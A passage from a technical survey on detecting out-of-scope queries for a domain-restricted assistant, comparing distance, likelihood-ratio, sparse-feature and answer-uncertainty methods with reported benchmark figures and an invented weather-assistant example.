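Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features. The researchers kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the combined in-distribution and OOD images varied most, using whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, and closed almost all of the gap to the oracle for the two vision transformers among the four networks.

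A rough calculation shows how irrelevant features can cause such a large loss. Suppose a network's vectors have 768 independent features, as many as in the standard version of BERT, and each has a variance of 1 among in-scope queries. Earthquake questions differ in only one feature, where their mean is 3 units from the in-scope mean. With that feature alone, the AUROC is about 0.97. With all 768, the average squared distance is only 9 higher for earthquake questions than for in-scope queries, whose squared distances have a standard deviation of about 39, so the AUROC falls to about 0.56.

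An operator can't determine from in-scope examples alone which feature to keep. Suppose one feature responds to words about earthquakes and another to words about insurance, and both are near zero for all the assistant's training queries. The first would help detect earthquake questions and the second insurance questions, but the training queries are the same whichever kind users later ask.

Li and colleagues found the same problem in practice. For one vision transformer, choosing the best 32 directions for *ImageNet-OOD* improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and species. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only in-distribution data to discount directions, gave little or no improvement on *ImageNet-OOD* except with the older convolutional networks.

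Training on off-topic examples only partly solves this. In another experiment, a classifier was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "OOD" class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. This agrees with the IBM results for an extra class.

### How probable the text is

A likelihood score doesn't need a classifier or intent labels. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a probability based on those before it. The log-likelihood of a text with T tokens is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

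log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, T, gives an average per token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. An average of −3.0 nats means the tokens have a typical probability of e^−3.0, or about 1 in 20. At −4.5 nats, it is about 1 in 90.

Without the division, the score depends heavily on length, because each extra token usually lowers the total. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used newsgroup posts as in-distribution data and film reviews from SST-2 as OOD data. With Llama 2 7B, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round because the reviews were much shorter than the posts.

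Averaging per token removes most of the effect of length, but other features unrelated to the topic still affect the score. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a model on DNA from known bacteria and used it to detect DNA from bacteria discovered later, with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood of a sequence depended strongly on how often the bases G and C appeared, which can be similar in known and unknown bacteria. Rare place names could similarly affect the scores of weather questions.

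Even a perfect model of in-scope queries wouldn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a query x is out of scope are:

P(out | x) / P(in | x) = [p(x | out) / p(x | in)] × [P(out) / P(in)]

A likelihood score estimates only p(x | in), so a model that fits the in-distribution data better can be worse at detecting OOD points. Li and colleagues illustrate this with one-dimensional data, where in-distribution points have a mean of 0, OOD points have a mean of 2, and both have a variance of 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 flags points far from 0 on either side. Its AUROC is about 0.86, because it wrongly flags in-distribution points far to the left. If the model's mean is instead far to the left of all the data, its likelihood falls from left to right. This orders the two groups better and raises the AUROC to about 0.92, even though the model describes the in-distribution data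 terribly.

They found a similar conflict in real data. The standard Mahalanobis method amounts to a generative model of a network's vectors, with one Gaussian for each ImageNet class. As they gradually replaced its estimated covariance with a much cruder one, the model fitted in-distribution images less well, but OOD detection improved at every step. Larger generative models of face photographs also fitted the faces better but were not consistently better at detecting other kinds of image.

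### Comparing two language models

The likelihood ratio supplies an estimate of the missing term, p(x | out). For a language model fine-tuned on in-scope text, the original base model can provide this estimate. The average log ratio per token is:

r(x) = (1/T) [log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)]

A low ratio suggests that the query is off-topic, because training on weather questions did little to make it more probable. In the invented example below, a plain likelihood score and the ratio give conflicting results.

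| Query | Weather-tuned model | Base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was that an earthquake just now? | −3.0 | −3.2 | 0.2 |
| Will it snow in Ystradgynlais tonight? | −4.5 | −5.4 | 0.9 |

The first two columns of figures are in nats per token. By plain likelihood, the snow question is more suspect because its tokens are less probable, mainly due to the rare town name. But the name is improbable under both models, so its effect largely cancels in the ratio, while tuning makes the rest of the question much more probable. Tuning raises the probability of the earthquake question much less, so the ratio correctly makes that question more suspect. If both queries have ten tokens, tuning makes the earthquake question about e^2, or 7, times as probable as it was under the base model, and the snow question about e^9, or 8,100, times as probable.

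By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood ratio is the best possible score if both distributions are correct. The base model is only a stand-in for the distribution of out-of-scope queries. It represents text in general, whereas the out-of-scope queries sent to a weather assistant are mostly short questions, many about related subjects.

For this reason, the ratio can still miss an earthquake question. Suppose a user asks, "Is it safe on the coast tonight after the earthquake?", and each of the ten words is one token. If tuning raises the log-probability of nine words by 0.9 nats each, because they are typical of storm questions, and lowers that of "earthquake" by 1 nat, the average ratio is (8.1 − 1)/10 = 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 would accept this question. The same threshold could wrongly reject an in-scope question in unfamiliar slang, since tuning on standard weather questions may hardly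 make it more probable.

Zhang and colleagues compared plain likelihood with the ratio on three sets of short requests. The figures below are for Llama 2 7B. The last column gives the AUROC of an older method that is based on Mahalanobis distance and also uses the intent labels.

| Dataset | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Mahalanobis with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
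| SNIPS, two intents held out | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio beat plain likelihood on all three datasets. On CLINC150, it did much worse than the method that used labels, perhaps because the labels divide supported requests into 150 groups, while the tuned model treats them all as one kind of text.

The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on spam text messages, with an AUROC of 0.866 against 0.960. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, and misspelled text is improbable under both models, so the ratio can look normal. When Zhang and colleagues trained the second model on spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to 1.000. That version needs off-topic examples, which most operators won't have for every subject.

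Other tests used existing language models tuned to answer questions in one field, MetaMath for maths and a second model for law. The out-of-distribution queries were ordinary questions, either yes-or-no questions from BoolQ or questions about practical tasks from PIQA. The ratio can use the likelihood of the question, of the model's own answer, or of the answer given the question.

| In-distribution field | OOD questions | Question alone | Answer alone | Answer given question |
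|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | BoolQ | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Maths | PIQA | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Law | BoolQ | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Law | PIQA | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.005 |

The version that worked best for maths gave the worst results for law. Only the answer-alone version beat chance in every case. The question-alone version ranked most pairs involving BoolQ the wrong way round, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to questions being short and uninformative. But the ratio worked well on ROSTD and SNIPS, where requests average only about seven words. Another possible reason is that the ROSTD and SNIPS models were tuned on the requests themselves, while a model tuned to give answers may have learned less about which questions are likely. Operators should test an existing fine-tuned assistant before using it this way.

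### The first ratios on dialogue requests

When Gangal and colleagues introduced ROSTD in 2019, they used much smaller language models and had no large pretrained model as the base. Following Ren and colleagues, they trained a background model on corrupted copies of the in-scope sentences. The corruption was meant to destroy most of the meaning but keep general features such as word frequencies, so that dividing by the background model's probability would cancel those features.

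They replaced each word with probability 0.5 and compared three ways to choose the replacement: uniformly from the vocabulary, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to the square root of frequency. They also built a generative classifier, which learns a separate text probability for each intent and adds them up:

P(x) = Σ_y P(x | y) P(y)

This lets a likelihood score use the intent labels. The table gives the AUROC for both kinds of model.

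| Score | ROSTD | SNIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, plain likelihood | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Language model, ratio with square-root replacement | 0.964 | 0.927 |
| Generative classifier, plain likelihood | 0.974 | 0.852 |
| Generative classifier, ratio with square-root replacement | 0.982 | 0.942 |

The ratio helped a lot on SNIPS but only a little on ROSTD. On ROSTD, the other two replacement methods lowered the language model's AUROC to 0.947 and 0.936, contrary to the paper's claim that ratios always beat plain likelihood. With the threshold set to catch 95% of out-of-scope sentences, plain likelihood wrongly flagged 18.9% of in-scope requests, and the three ratios wrongly flagged between 20.1% and 42.2%. If ROSTD's out-of-scope sentences differ in general wording as well as subject, a background model could cancel some of the differences that made them easy to detect.

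One of the largest gains on ROSTD came from a small change to a confidence score. Entropy, which is equivalent to measuring how close a classifier's prediction is to a uniform distribution, had an AUROC of 0.769. Replacing the uniform distribution with the actual frequencies of the intents in the training data raised it to 0.958. ROSTD's intents are very unequal in size, so a classifier with little evidence may assign more probability to the common ones instead of spreading it evenly. On SNIPS, where the intents are about equally common, the change made almost no difference.

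### Sparse features instead of a second model

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses the internal activity of one language model that has had no extra training, whereas a likelihood ratio needs two versions of a model. For each layer, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activity into about 16,000 features, of which only a few are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable subjects, such as financial results.

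The method averages the features over all tokens, removes those that are active in too many kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest in each layer. It then counts how often, in in-scope texts, a feature in one layer appears together with a feature in the next. A new text gets a high detection score if its pairs of features were rare or absent in those texts. In a simpler version that only checked whether features or pairs had occurred in in-scope texts, using pairs instead of single features raised the average AUROC from 0.845 to 0.916.

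The paper compares this method with the likelihood ratio on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. The AG News figures give the range over four tests, each with a different in-scope topic.

| Dataset | Ratio, 2B | Ratio, 9B | Sparse features, 2B | Sparse features, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| SNIPS | 0.975 | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.900 |
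| AG News | 0.73 to 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| CLINC150 | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.739 | 0.836 |

Sparse features had a clear advantage only on AG News. All four of its topics come from the same kind of news writing, so tuning a model on business news probably also raises the likelihood it assigns to sports news. This would weaken the ratio in the same way as the storm-like wording in the earthquake question. The sparse method may depend less on style, since it removes very common features and keeps the strongest of the rest. It was less useful when the whole source changed. On film reviews against newsgroup posts, its AUROC with the 2B model was 0.917, compared with 0.998 for the ratio.

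The paper suggests the larger model's extra capacity partly helps with CLINC150's overlapping intents. But the larger model did worse with this method on the other three datasets, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The paper follows Arora and colleagues in measuring the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts. At that threshold on CLINC150, a detector using the 2B model would reject 83% of supported requests with sparse features and 56% with the ratio. On ROSTD, it would reject about 18% and 17%, respectively.

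Most of the Business and Sci/Tech articles described earlier fit both topics, which is good evidence that the sparse method's most confident mistakes may be problems with the labels. However, the paper doesn't count how many of the method's errors were like this, so the evidence doesn't justify dismissing all of them.

The features it lists as explanations are weaker evidence. Some match the articles well, such as one for business acquisitions, but one pair for an article about messaging software included a feature labelled "electron interactions and superconductivity". The listed pairs are also the ones that added most to each article's suspicion score, so they can't directly explain why the total was low.

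### What in-scope examples can't determine

The difficulty of choosing features without off-topic examples is part of a more general limit. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when an algorithm can learn to detect OOD inputs from in-distribution examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its type of model can achieve. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions under consideration.

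One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either distribution. A user might send "Are we safe here?" because of a storm or an earthquake. Suppose this message makes up 2% of in-scope messages and 6% of out-of-scope ones, and a share α of all messages is out of scope. Accepting it adds 0.06α to the error rate and flagging it adds 0.02(1 − α), so accepting is better only when α is below 0.25. In-scope training messages contain no information about α or the 6%, so they aren't enough to determine which choice is better. Fang and colleagues prove that detection isn't learnable under such overlap if the available models include one that makes no errors on in-distribution inputs and another that makes none on out-of-distribution inputs.

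They prove that, even without overlap, standard neural networks and score-based detectors such as MSP and energy can learn detection across all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Text with a length limit meets this condition, but that doesn't help much. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word sequences, and an algorithm that made no assumptions about unseen queries could accept only exact copies of its training examples.

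In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so the problem isn't just choosing a threshold. They concluded that no single algorithm should be expected to work in every situation.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more positive conclusion for some cases, but first strengthened the negative result. They showed that detection isn't always learnable, even with no overlap, no limit on the type of model and as many examples as an algorithm requires in each case. Across all such cases, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of messages that are out of scope. If that share is a fifth, the bound is 16%, while accepting every message would give an error of only 20%.

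They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the class of models is simple enough and contains a perfect detector. The counterexample uses sets that each contain every number from 0 to 1 except one. A finite sample of accepted numbers leaves infinitely many candidates for the missing number, and every OOD input could be that number. Similarly, a collection of weather questions with none about earthquakes doesn't show whether the operator excluded earthquakes or didn't collect any examples.

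Detection becomes learnable if the algorithm is given a distance τ such that every OOD input is more than τ from every in-distribution one. It can then safely accept anything within τ of a training example, which is nearest-neighbour detection with k = 1. The number of examples needed may depend on the distribution, unless the algorithm is also given a limit on how widely the in-distribution inputs are spread. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection can work without a fixed gap if either distribution is smooth enough, with a known limit on how quickly its density can change.

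These theorems concern guarantees across whole families of distributions, so they don't rule out good results in a particular deployment. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as a gap. That explanation is plausible for recipe requests sent to a weather assistant. But earthquake questions can be very close to storm questions in a network's representation, and the operator usually won't know whether there is a gap, or how large it is, without collecting some earthquake questions.

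## Answer uncertainty in large language models

Many newer assistants have no intent classifier. Instead, the operator connects a general-purpose language model to a forecast service and instructs it to answer questions about the weather. Such a model doesn't have to assign the earthquake question to one of a few weather intents, so it can answer the question directly, and often does so well.

A large language model's uncertainty is about what to answer, so it can be low whether or not the operator wants the model to answer. A classifier's uncertainty is at least somewhat related to the assistant's scope, because it is about which supported intent a query belongs to.

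### Scoring an answer

The simplest score uses the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of its own answer y to a query q. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) takes the average negative log-probability over the answer's T tokens:

u(y) = −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | q, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The likelihood scores described earlier measured how probable the question was. This one measures how probable the answer is, given the question.

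Differences in wording can distort this score. "Rain is likely on Friday" and "Friday will probably be wet" mean the same thing, but the model has to divide its probability between them. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, compares meanings instead. The system puts the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. A smaller language model usually does the sorting, and puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. If n_c of the k answers fall into group c, the semantic entropy is:

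H = −Σ_c (n_c/k) log(n_c/k)

A common variant weights each answer by its probability instead of counting all answers equally.

A system can get a model's stated confidence by asking it to rate its confidence as a percentage. It can also show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the token "True".

Token probability and semantic entropy can give very different estimates of a model's uncertainty. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, answered a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The model answered "D" with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. The two figures probably come from different sampling settings, since a model that gave "D" nearly all the probability would almost never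 produce three other letters in five tries. The example still suggests that the confidence of a single answer can depend heavily on how the system generates it.

### Ten answers about earthquakes and ten about rain

Suppose the weather assistant's model has no live forecast, and the system samples ten answers to each of two questions. The counts are invented.

For "What causes earthquakes?", all ten answers say that rock slips along a fault. They form one group, so the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0.

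For "Will it rain on Friday?", five answers say yes, three say no and two say only in the morning. The entropy is:

H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

The in-scope question looks more suspect than the earthquake question. No threshold can fix this, because the earthquake question has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so any threshold that flags it would flag every question. Token probability and stated confidence would probably rank the two questions in the same order, since high confidence is justified for the answer about earthquakes but not for the one about Friday.

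Semantic entropy also can't distinguish answers from refusals. If the operator's instructions lead the model to refuse the earthquake question all ten times, the refusals form one group and the entropy is again zero.

### Rainproof: unfamiliar inputs that a model handles well

*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) is an early test of output probabilities as OOD detectors for text-generating models. Its models were much smaller and more specialised than current assistants, so its detection figures are mainly of historical interest.

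Their detector uses only the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token. One version measures how far these probabilities are from uniform and averages the result over the output. As written, the formula scores inputs highest when the model is most sure of each next token, although the paper also describes the score as average uncertainty. Another version averages the probabilities over the output and compares the result with stored averages from in-distribution inputs. An input is suspect if its average is far from even the closest stored one.

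For translation, the researchers moved from everyday sentences to news, legal and medical texts. For dialogue, they took a model fine-tuned on one set of task-oriented conversations and tested it on other material, including meetings, everyday conversations and scripted scenes. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these changes in material.

| Score | New subjects in translation | New kinds of dialogue |
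|---|---|---|
| MSP, averaged over the output | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Likelihood of the output | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rainproof, without reference texts | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rainproof, with reference texts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The dialogue sets differ in style and setting as well as subject, so even the best result is weak evidence about a question as close to the system's domain as the earthquake one.

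Darrin and colleagues found that filtering out-of-distribution inputs can lower average translation quality. They set each detector's threshold to keep at least 80% of in-distribution inputs, then scored the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. Before filtering, the models translated new subjects almost as well as familiar ones, with an average BLEU of 43.3 against 46.9. After filtering with MSP, the average for the remaining new-subject texts fell to 33.4, because MSP had removed many texts that the models translated well and kept many that they translated badly.

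A detector that is good at recognising unfamiliar subjects can still be poor at identifying bad outputs. Filtering by likelihood raised the new-subject average to 47.5, and Rainproof without reference texts raised it to 46.2. Rainproof with reference texts had the highest AUROC on new subjects, but it lowered the average to 37.4.

In translation, removing a well-translated text is a mistake, but the weather assistant's operator wants to remove the earthquake question even if the model would answer it excellently. If the operator judged a scope detector by the quality of the remaining answers, every correct rejection of a well-answered question would count against the detector.

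Darrin and colleagues also tested BLOOMZ, a larger multilingual model that follows instructions. They used German as the out-of-distribution language because the model's builders had not specifically included it in training. The scores that needed no reference texts had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.59, while Rainproof with reference texts reached 0.71. Output probabilities alone were therefore barely useful for this model, even for detecting a change of language.

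### Where semantic entropy fails

Semantic entropy also has problems with its intended task, catching hallucinations (fluent but false statements), because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, report that in some datasets, when all sampled answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong nearly half the time. Semantic entropy is zero for all of these questions, so its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers among them is exactly 0.50. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can give false answers with high certainty even to questions they can otherwise answer correctly.

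Ma and colleagues keep the grouping step but replace the probabilities with logits. Like the energy score for classifiers, the size of the logits may reflect how well training covered the question. On questions where all the answers agreed, this change raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.67. It probably wouldn't help flag general questions about earthquakes, which training covered thoroughly.

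Long answers cause the opposite problem. One answer might say that earthquakes happen when rock slips along a fault, and another might say the same and add that this is most common at plate boundaries. The longer answer implies the shorter one but not vice versa, so they go into different groups. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the length of a model's answers and the number of groups. If all ten answers end up in separate groups, the entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats, however similar they are.

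If an assistant writes a paragraph each time, its answers to the earthquake question could therefore have high entropy, but so would its answers to a request to explain a cold front. Nguyen and colleagues instead measure how similar each pair of answers is, so that ten answers with small differences count as less uncertain than ten that have nothing in common. This improved the detection of wrong answers, but it would also lower the uncertainty score for ten similar explanations of earthquakes, making the question less likely to be flagged.

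*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests 16 uncertainty methods on five language models with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, another accepts any of several, and the third leaves out details needed to answer it. The paper evaluates each method by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if the method's uncertainty scores rank answers by quality no better than chance and 1 if they rank them perfectly. For the last column, the researchers mixed incomplete questions with single-answer ones and counted any response to an incomplete question as wrong unless the model asked for clarification.

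| Method | One correct answer | Several correct answers | Incomplete questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Uncertainty was too high for questions with several correct answers. If a model divides its probability equally among N valid answers, each has a probability of 1/N and an uncertainty of log N. For example, a user might ask the weather assistant to name one dry day this week when there are four. A model that can identify all four could have an uncertainty of log 4, or 1.39 nats, even though the question is in scope and easy.

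Uncertainty was too low for incomplete questions because the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently. For example, a weather assistant asked "Are we safe here?" might give ten matching answers about the wind. In a smaller test of two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, the researchers found the same decline when they added these kinds of question.

A model's internal activity may still contain the information needed to recognise an ambiguous question. In *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), semantic entropy separated ambiguous medical questions from clear ones with AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.62, while a classifier trained on the models' internal activity separated them almost perfectly. As with the linear classifier on banking requests, the output-based score missed information that a classifier with suitable training examples could use.

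The methods also differ in which questions they rank as most uncertain. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) compared the 10% of science questions that each of three methods ranked as most uncertain for one 32-billion-parameter model. The lists from semantic entropy and from a method that asks the model whether its answer is true shared only about 15% of their questions (a Jaccard index of 0.080), compared with 10% for two random lists. Chen, Da and colleagues argue that such methods measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are true.

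### Confidence before answering

Sampling ten answers is slow and takes a lot of compute. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating, before the model generates anything, whether it can answer a question. Since the score depends only on the query, it might seem closer to a scope detector.

Their starting point is a prompt that asks the model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer the query accurately. The system doesn't wait for a reply. It takes the logits for the two words and computes:

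P(Yes) = exp(z_Yes) / (exp(z_Yes) + exp(z_No))

With invented logits of 4 and 1 for "Why do earthquakes cause tsunamis?", P(Yes) is about 0.95. With invented logits of 1 and 2 for "Will it rain on Friday?", it is about 0.27. The in-scope question again looks more likely to be off-topic, because the prompt concerns the model's ability and doesn't mention the operator's scope. Using a prompt about whether the question belongs to a weather service would create a different detector that needs a description of that service.

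Chen and colleagues improve on P(Yes) with a score called Internal Confidence. They compute P(Yes) at each of the model's layers and at several of the last tokens, not just at the last layer and token. They then take a weighted average, whose weights fall exponentially with the square of the distance from the last layer and token. With their standard setting, the second-to-last layer counts 37% as much as the last, and the one before it only 2%.

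Tests of Internal Confidence used trivia questions, school science questions and mathematics problems. A query counted as answerable if the model got it right when always choosing the most probable next token. Internal Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.598 with the smallest of three models, 0.642 with the next and 0.671 with the largest, Qwen2.5 14B. On average, it beat the other query-level methods, apart from a tie with the basic P(Yes) on the smallest model, but its scores are modest.

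The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On the mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 14B, it took 0.3 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 0.668. Semantic entropy took 152 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.600. The probability of the whole answer took 25 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.685, so Internal Confidence was not the most accurate method in this comparison, contrary to the paper's text.

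### What researchers have tested instead

A brief search of preprints found no experiment that tests semantic entropy, stated confidence or query-level uncertainty on near-domain out-of-scope queries, though one may exist. Most published tests measure whether answers are correct. For instance, Ma and colleagues gave models general-knowledge questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and measured whether the wrong ones had higher uncertainty. The model is supposed to answer every question in such a test. A correct, confident answer about tsunamis would therefore count as a success for the uncertainty method, even though the weather assistant should not have answered the question.

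These tests don't produce a clear winner either. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) compares token likelihood, semantic entropy and stated confidence on general-knowledge questions, using models including GPT-5.2. No method was best at both ranking answers and giving confidence levels that matched how often the answers were right. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), Ou, Liang and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming. The two most reliable methods measure agreement among sampled answers.

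Ou and colleagues also found that, among the models whose internals they could access, larger ones had lower uncertainty across the methods. If this pattern extends to earthquake questions, better models will make answer uncertainty less useful for flagging those questions.

The experiments closest to the missing one score the query rather than the answer. In *SCOPE*, described in the section on unsupported requests, a confidence score from Llama 2 7B did slightly worse than chance at separating supported from unsupported banking requests. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tests LLaMA models, without further training, on held-out intents from CLINC150's banking and travel domains. Distance scores did much worse on these near-domain requests than on texts from unrelated datasets, but they improved as the models grew, especially at 65 billion parameters. Distance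 between queries may therefore be a better signal of off-topic queries in larger models, even as those models become less uncertain about their answers.

Zaera and colleagues combine a language model with an uncertainty score that measures how badly a small classifier's representation of the query can be rebuilt from its representations of its training queries. The score is closer to a distance score than to answer uncertainty, because it compares the query with supported requests.

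*ELOQ* (2024) defines out-of-scope questions differently, as those a given document doesn't answer. Classifiers trained on language models' internal representations detected such questions more reliably than the models did when asked directly. *OffTopicEval* (2025) separates related off-topic questions from unrelated ones, but tests how models behave when told their role, not how uncertain they are.

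### When answer uncertainty does help

Some near-domain questions are also beyond what the model can know. Answering "Was that an earthquake just now?", unlike "What causes earthquakes?", requires live seismic data. *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers* (2025) finds that entropy predicts errors much better on questions that need little or no reasoning, and concludes that entropy mainly reveals missing knowledge. Ou and colleagues suggest that a model may be uncertain about events after its training or may give overconfident wrong answers, but they don't measure how often either happens.

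The assistant's tools affect whether this uncertainty is useful. In the invented example below, the model gives three kinds of reply to the live earthquake question, 4 of one kind and 3 of each of the others. The figures shown are semantic entropies in nats.

| Query | In scope? | No live data | Live forecast only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it rain on Friday? | yes | 1.03 | 0 |
| Was that an earthquake just now? | no | 1.09 | 1.09 |
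| What causes earthquakes? | no | 0 | 0 |

Without live data, the rain question and the live earthquake question have almost the same entropy. With a forecast service, the model can give the same answer about rain on Friday every time, so an entropy threshold can separate the two questions. The general earthquake question still has an entropy of zero, so the system accepts it.

Even for the live question, semantic entropy works only if the model guesses. If the model replies all ten times that it has no seismic data, the entropy is zero, although that reply would be a useful signal. Stated confidence and P(Yes) could also detect the problem if the model recognises that it lacks the data.

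*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) finds that when models lack the ability to answer a question, they seldom say so and tend to cite missing documents or an ambiguous question instead. This may matter less for the earthquake question, where missing information is the problem, than for a question that needs reasoning beyond the model's ability.

A system might also respond to high uncertainty by looking for more information. Chen and colleagues use low Internal Confidence to decide when a model should consult retrieved documents or pass the question to a larger model. A weather assistant that did this with web search could find a seismic bulletin and answer the earthquake question correctly. Its uncertainty would disappear, but the question would still be outside the operator's scope.

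## Detectors that are given the scope

Uncertainty scores lack information about an assistant's scope. An operator can give a detector this information by supplying off-topic queries for training, the documents the assistant answers from, or a written description of the assistant's purpose. The table lists the main methods, with example inputs for the weather assistant.

| Method | What the operator supplies | For the weather assistant |
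|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | off-topic queries, used to make the existing intents less certain | questions about insurance and volcanoes |
| Added class | off-topic queries, labelled as an extra intent | the same questions, labelled "other" |
| Distance to documents | the assistant's document collection | pages on forecasts and warnings |
| System prompt | a written scope, read by the model that answers | "Refer earthquake questions to USGS" |
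| Off-topic classifier | a written scope, read by a separate model | the same text |
| Boundary pairs | similar queries from both sides of the boundary | "Is a tsunami coming?" and "Was that an earthquake?" |

### Off-topic examples in training

Outlier exposure adds off-topic examples to a classifier's training without giving them a label of their own. The classifier instead learns to spread its probability evenly over the intents it already has. Li and colleagues write the training loss as:

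L = E_in[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_out[CE(f(x′), y_u)]

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, and E is an average over the supported or off-topic examples. The target is the correct intent y for a supported query x and the uniform distribution y_u for an off-topic query x′. The parameter α sets the weight of the off-topic queries in the loss.

In the earlier invented example, a classifier with four intents gave "storm warning" a probability of 0.97 for the earthquake question. The cross-entropy for that question is −(1/4) Σ_k log p_k, or about 3.53. Its minimum is log 4, or about 1.39, reached when every intent has probability 0.25. If the earthquake question is among the training outliers, training pushes its MSP down from 0.97 towards 0.25, low enough for a threshold to catch.

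Li and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs from another collection as outliers. Detection improved on most of their tests with new classes but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look very different from the photographs. The classifier also became less accurate on CIFAR-10. On pictures whose style or quality had changed but whose labels still applied, accuracy fell by more than 10%.

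This loss of accuracy matters for the storm question in fishing slang, which the weather assistant should answer. Training a classifier to give low confidence to a wide range of unfamiliar text could also lower its confidence on the slang. Training on near-domain outliers, such as earthquake questions, may also lower confidence on storm questions, because the two share phrases such as "on the coast tonight".

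A classifier can be given an extra class for off-topic queries. Li and colleagues call this the most natural way to fix a classifier that can only choose among supported classes, but they found that it works only when the training outliers resemble the ones that arrive later. In their keyboard-and-porcupine test, described earlier, the classifier did poorly on the near-domain cases, hamsters and mice, which were more similar to the supported classes than to the training outliers.

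They doubt that operators can usually collect representative outliers, and give self-driving cars as an example, since each strange object on a road may be new. The operator of a weather assistant is in a somewhat better position and can guess many of the neighbouring subjects, such as earthquakes, volcanoes, tides and travel delays. The detector could still miss a subject that nobody thought to include.

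### Distance to the assistant's documents

Many assistants answer questions using passages they retrieve from a fixed collection of documents. The collection already describes what the assistant can answer, so a detector can use it without a list of intents.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls a query out-of-domain if the documents can't support an answer. It treats the operator's policy on what the assistant may answer as a separate question. The two can conflict. The weather assistant may have a page on tsunamis that explains how earthquakes cause them, so its documents support an answer about that, even if the operator wants all earthquake questions referred elsewhere.

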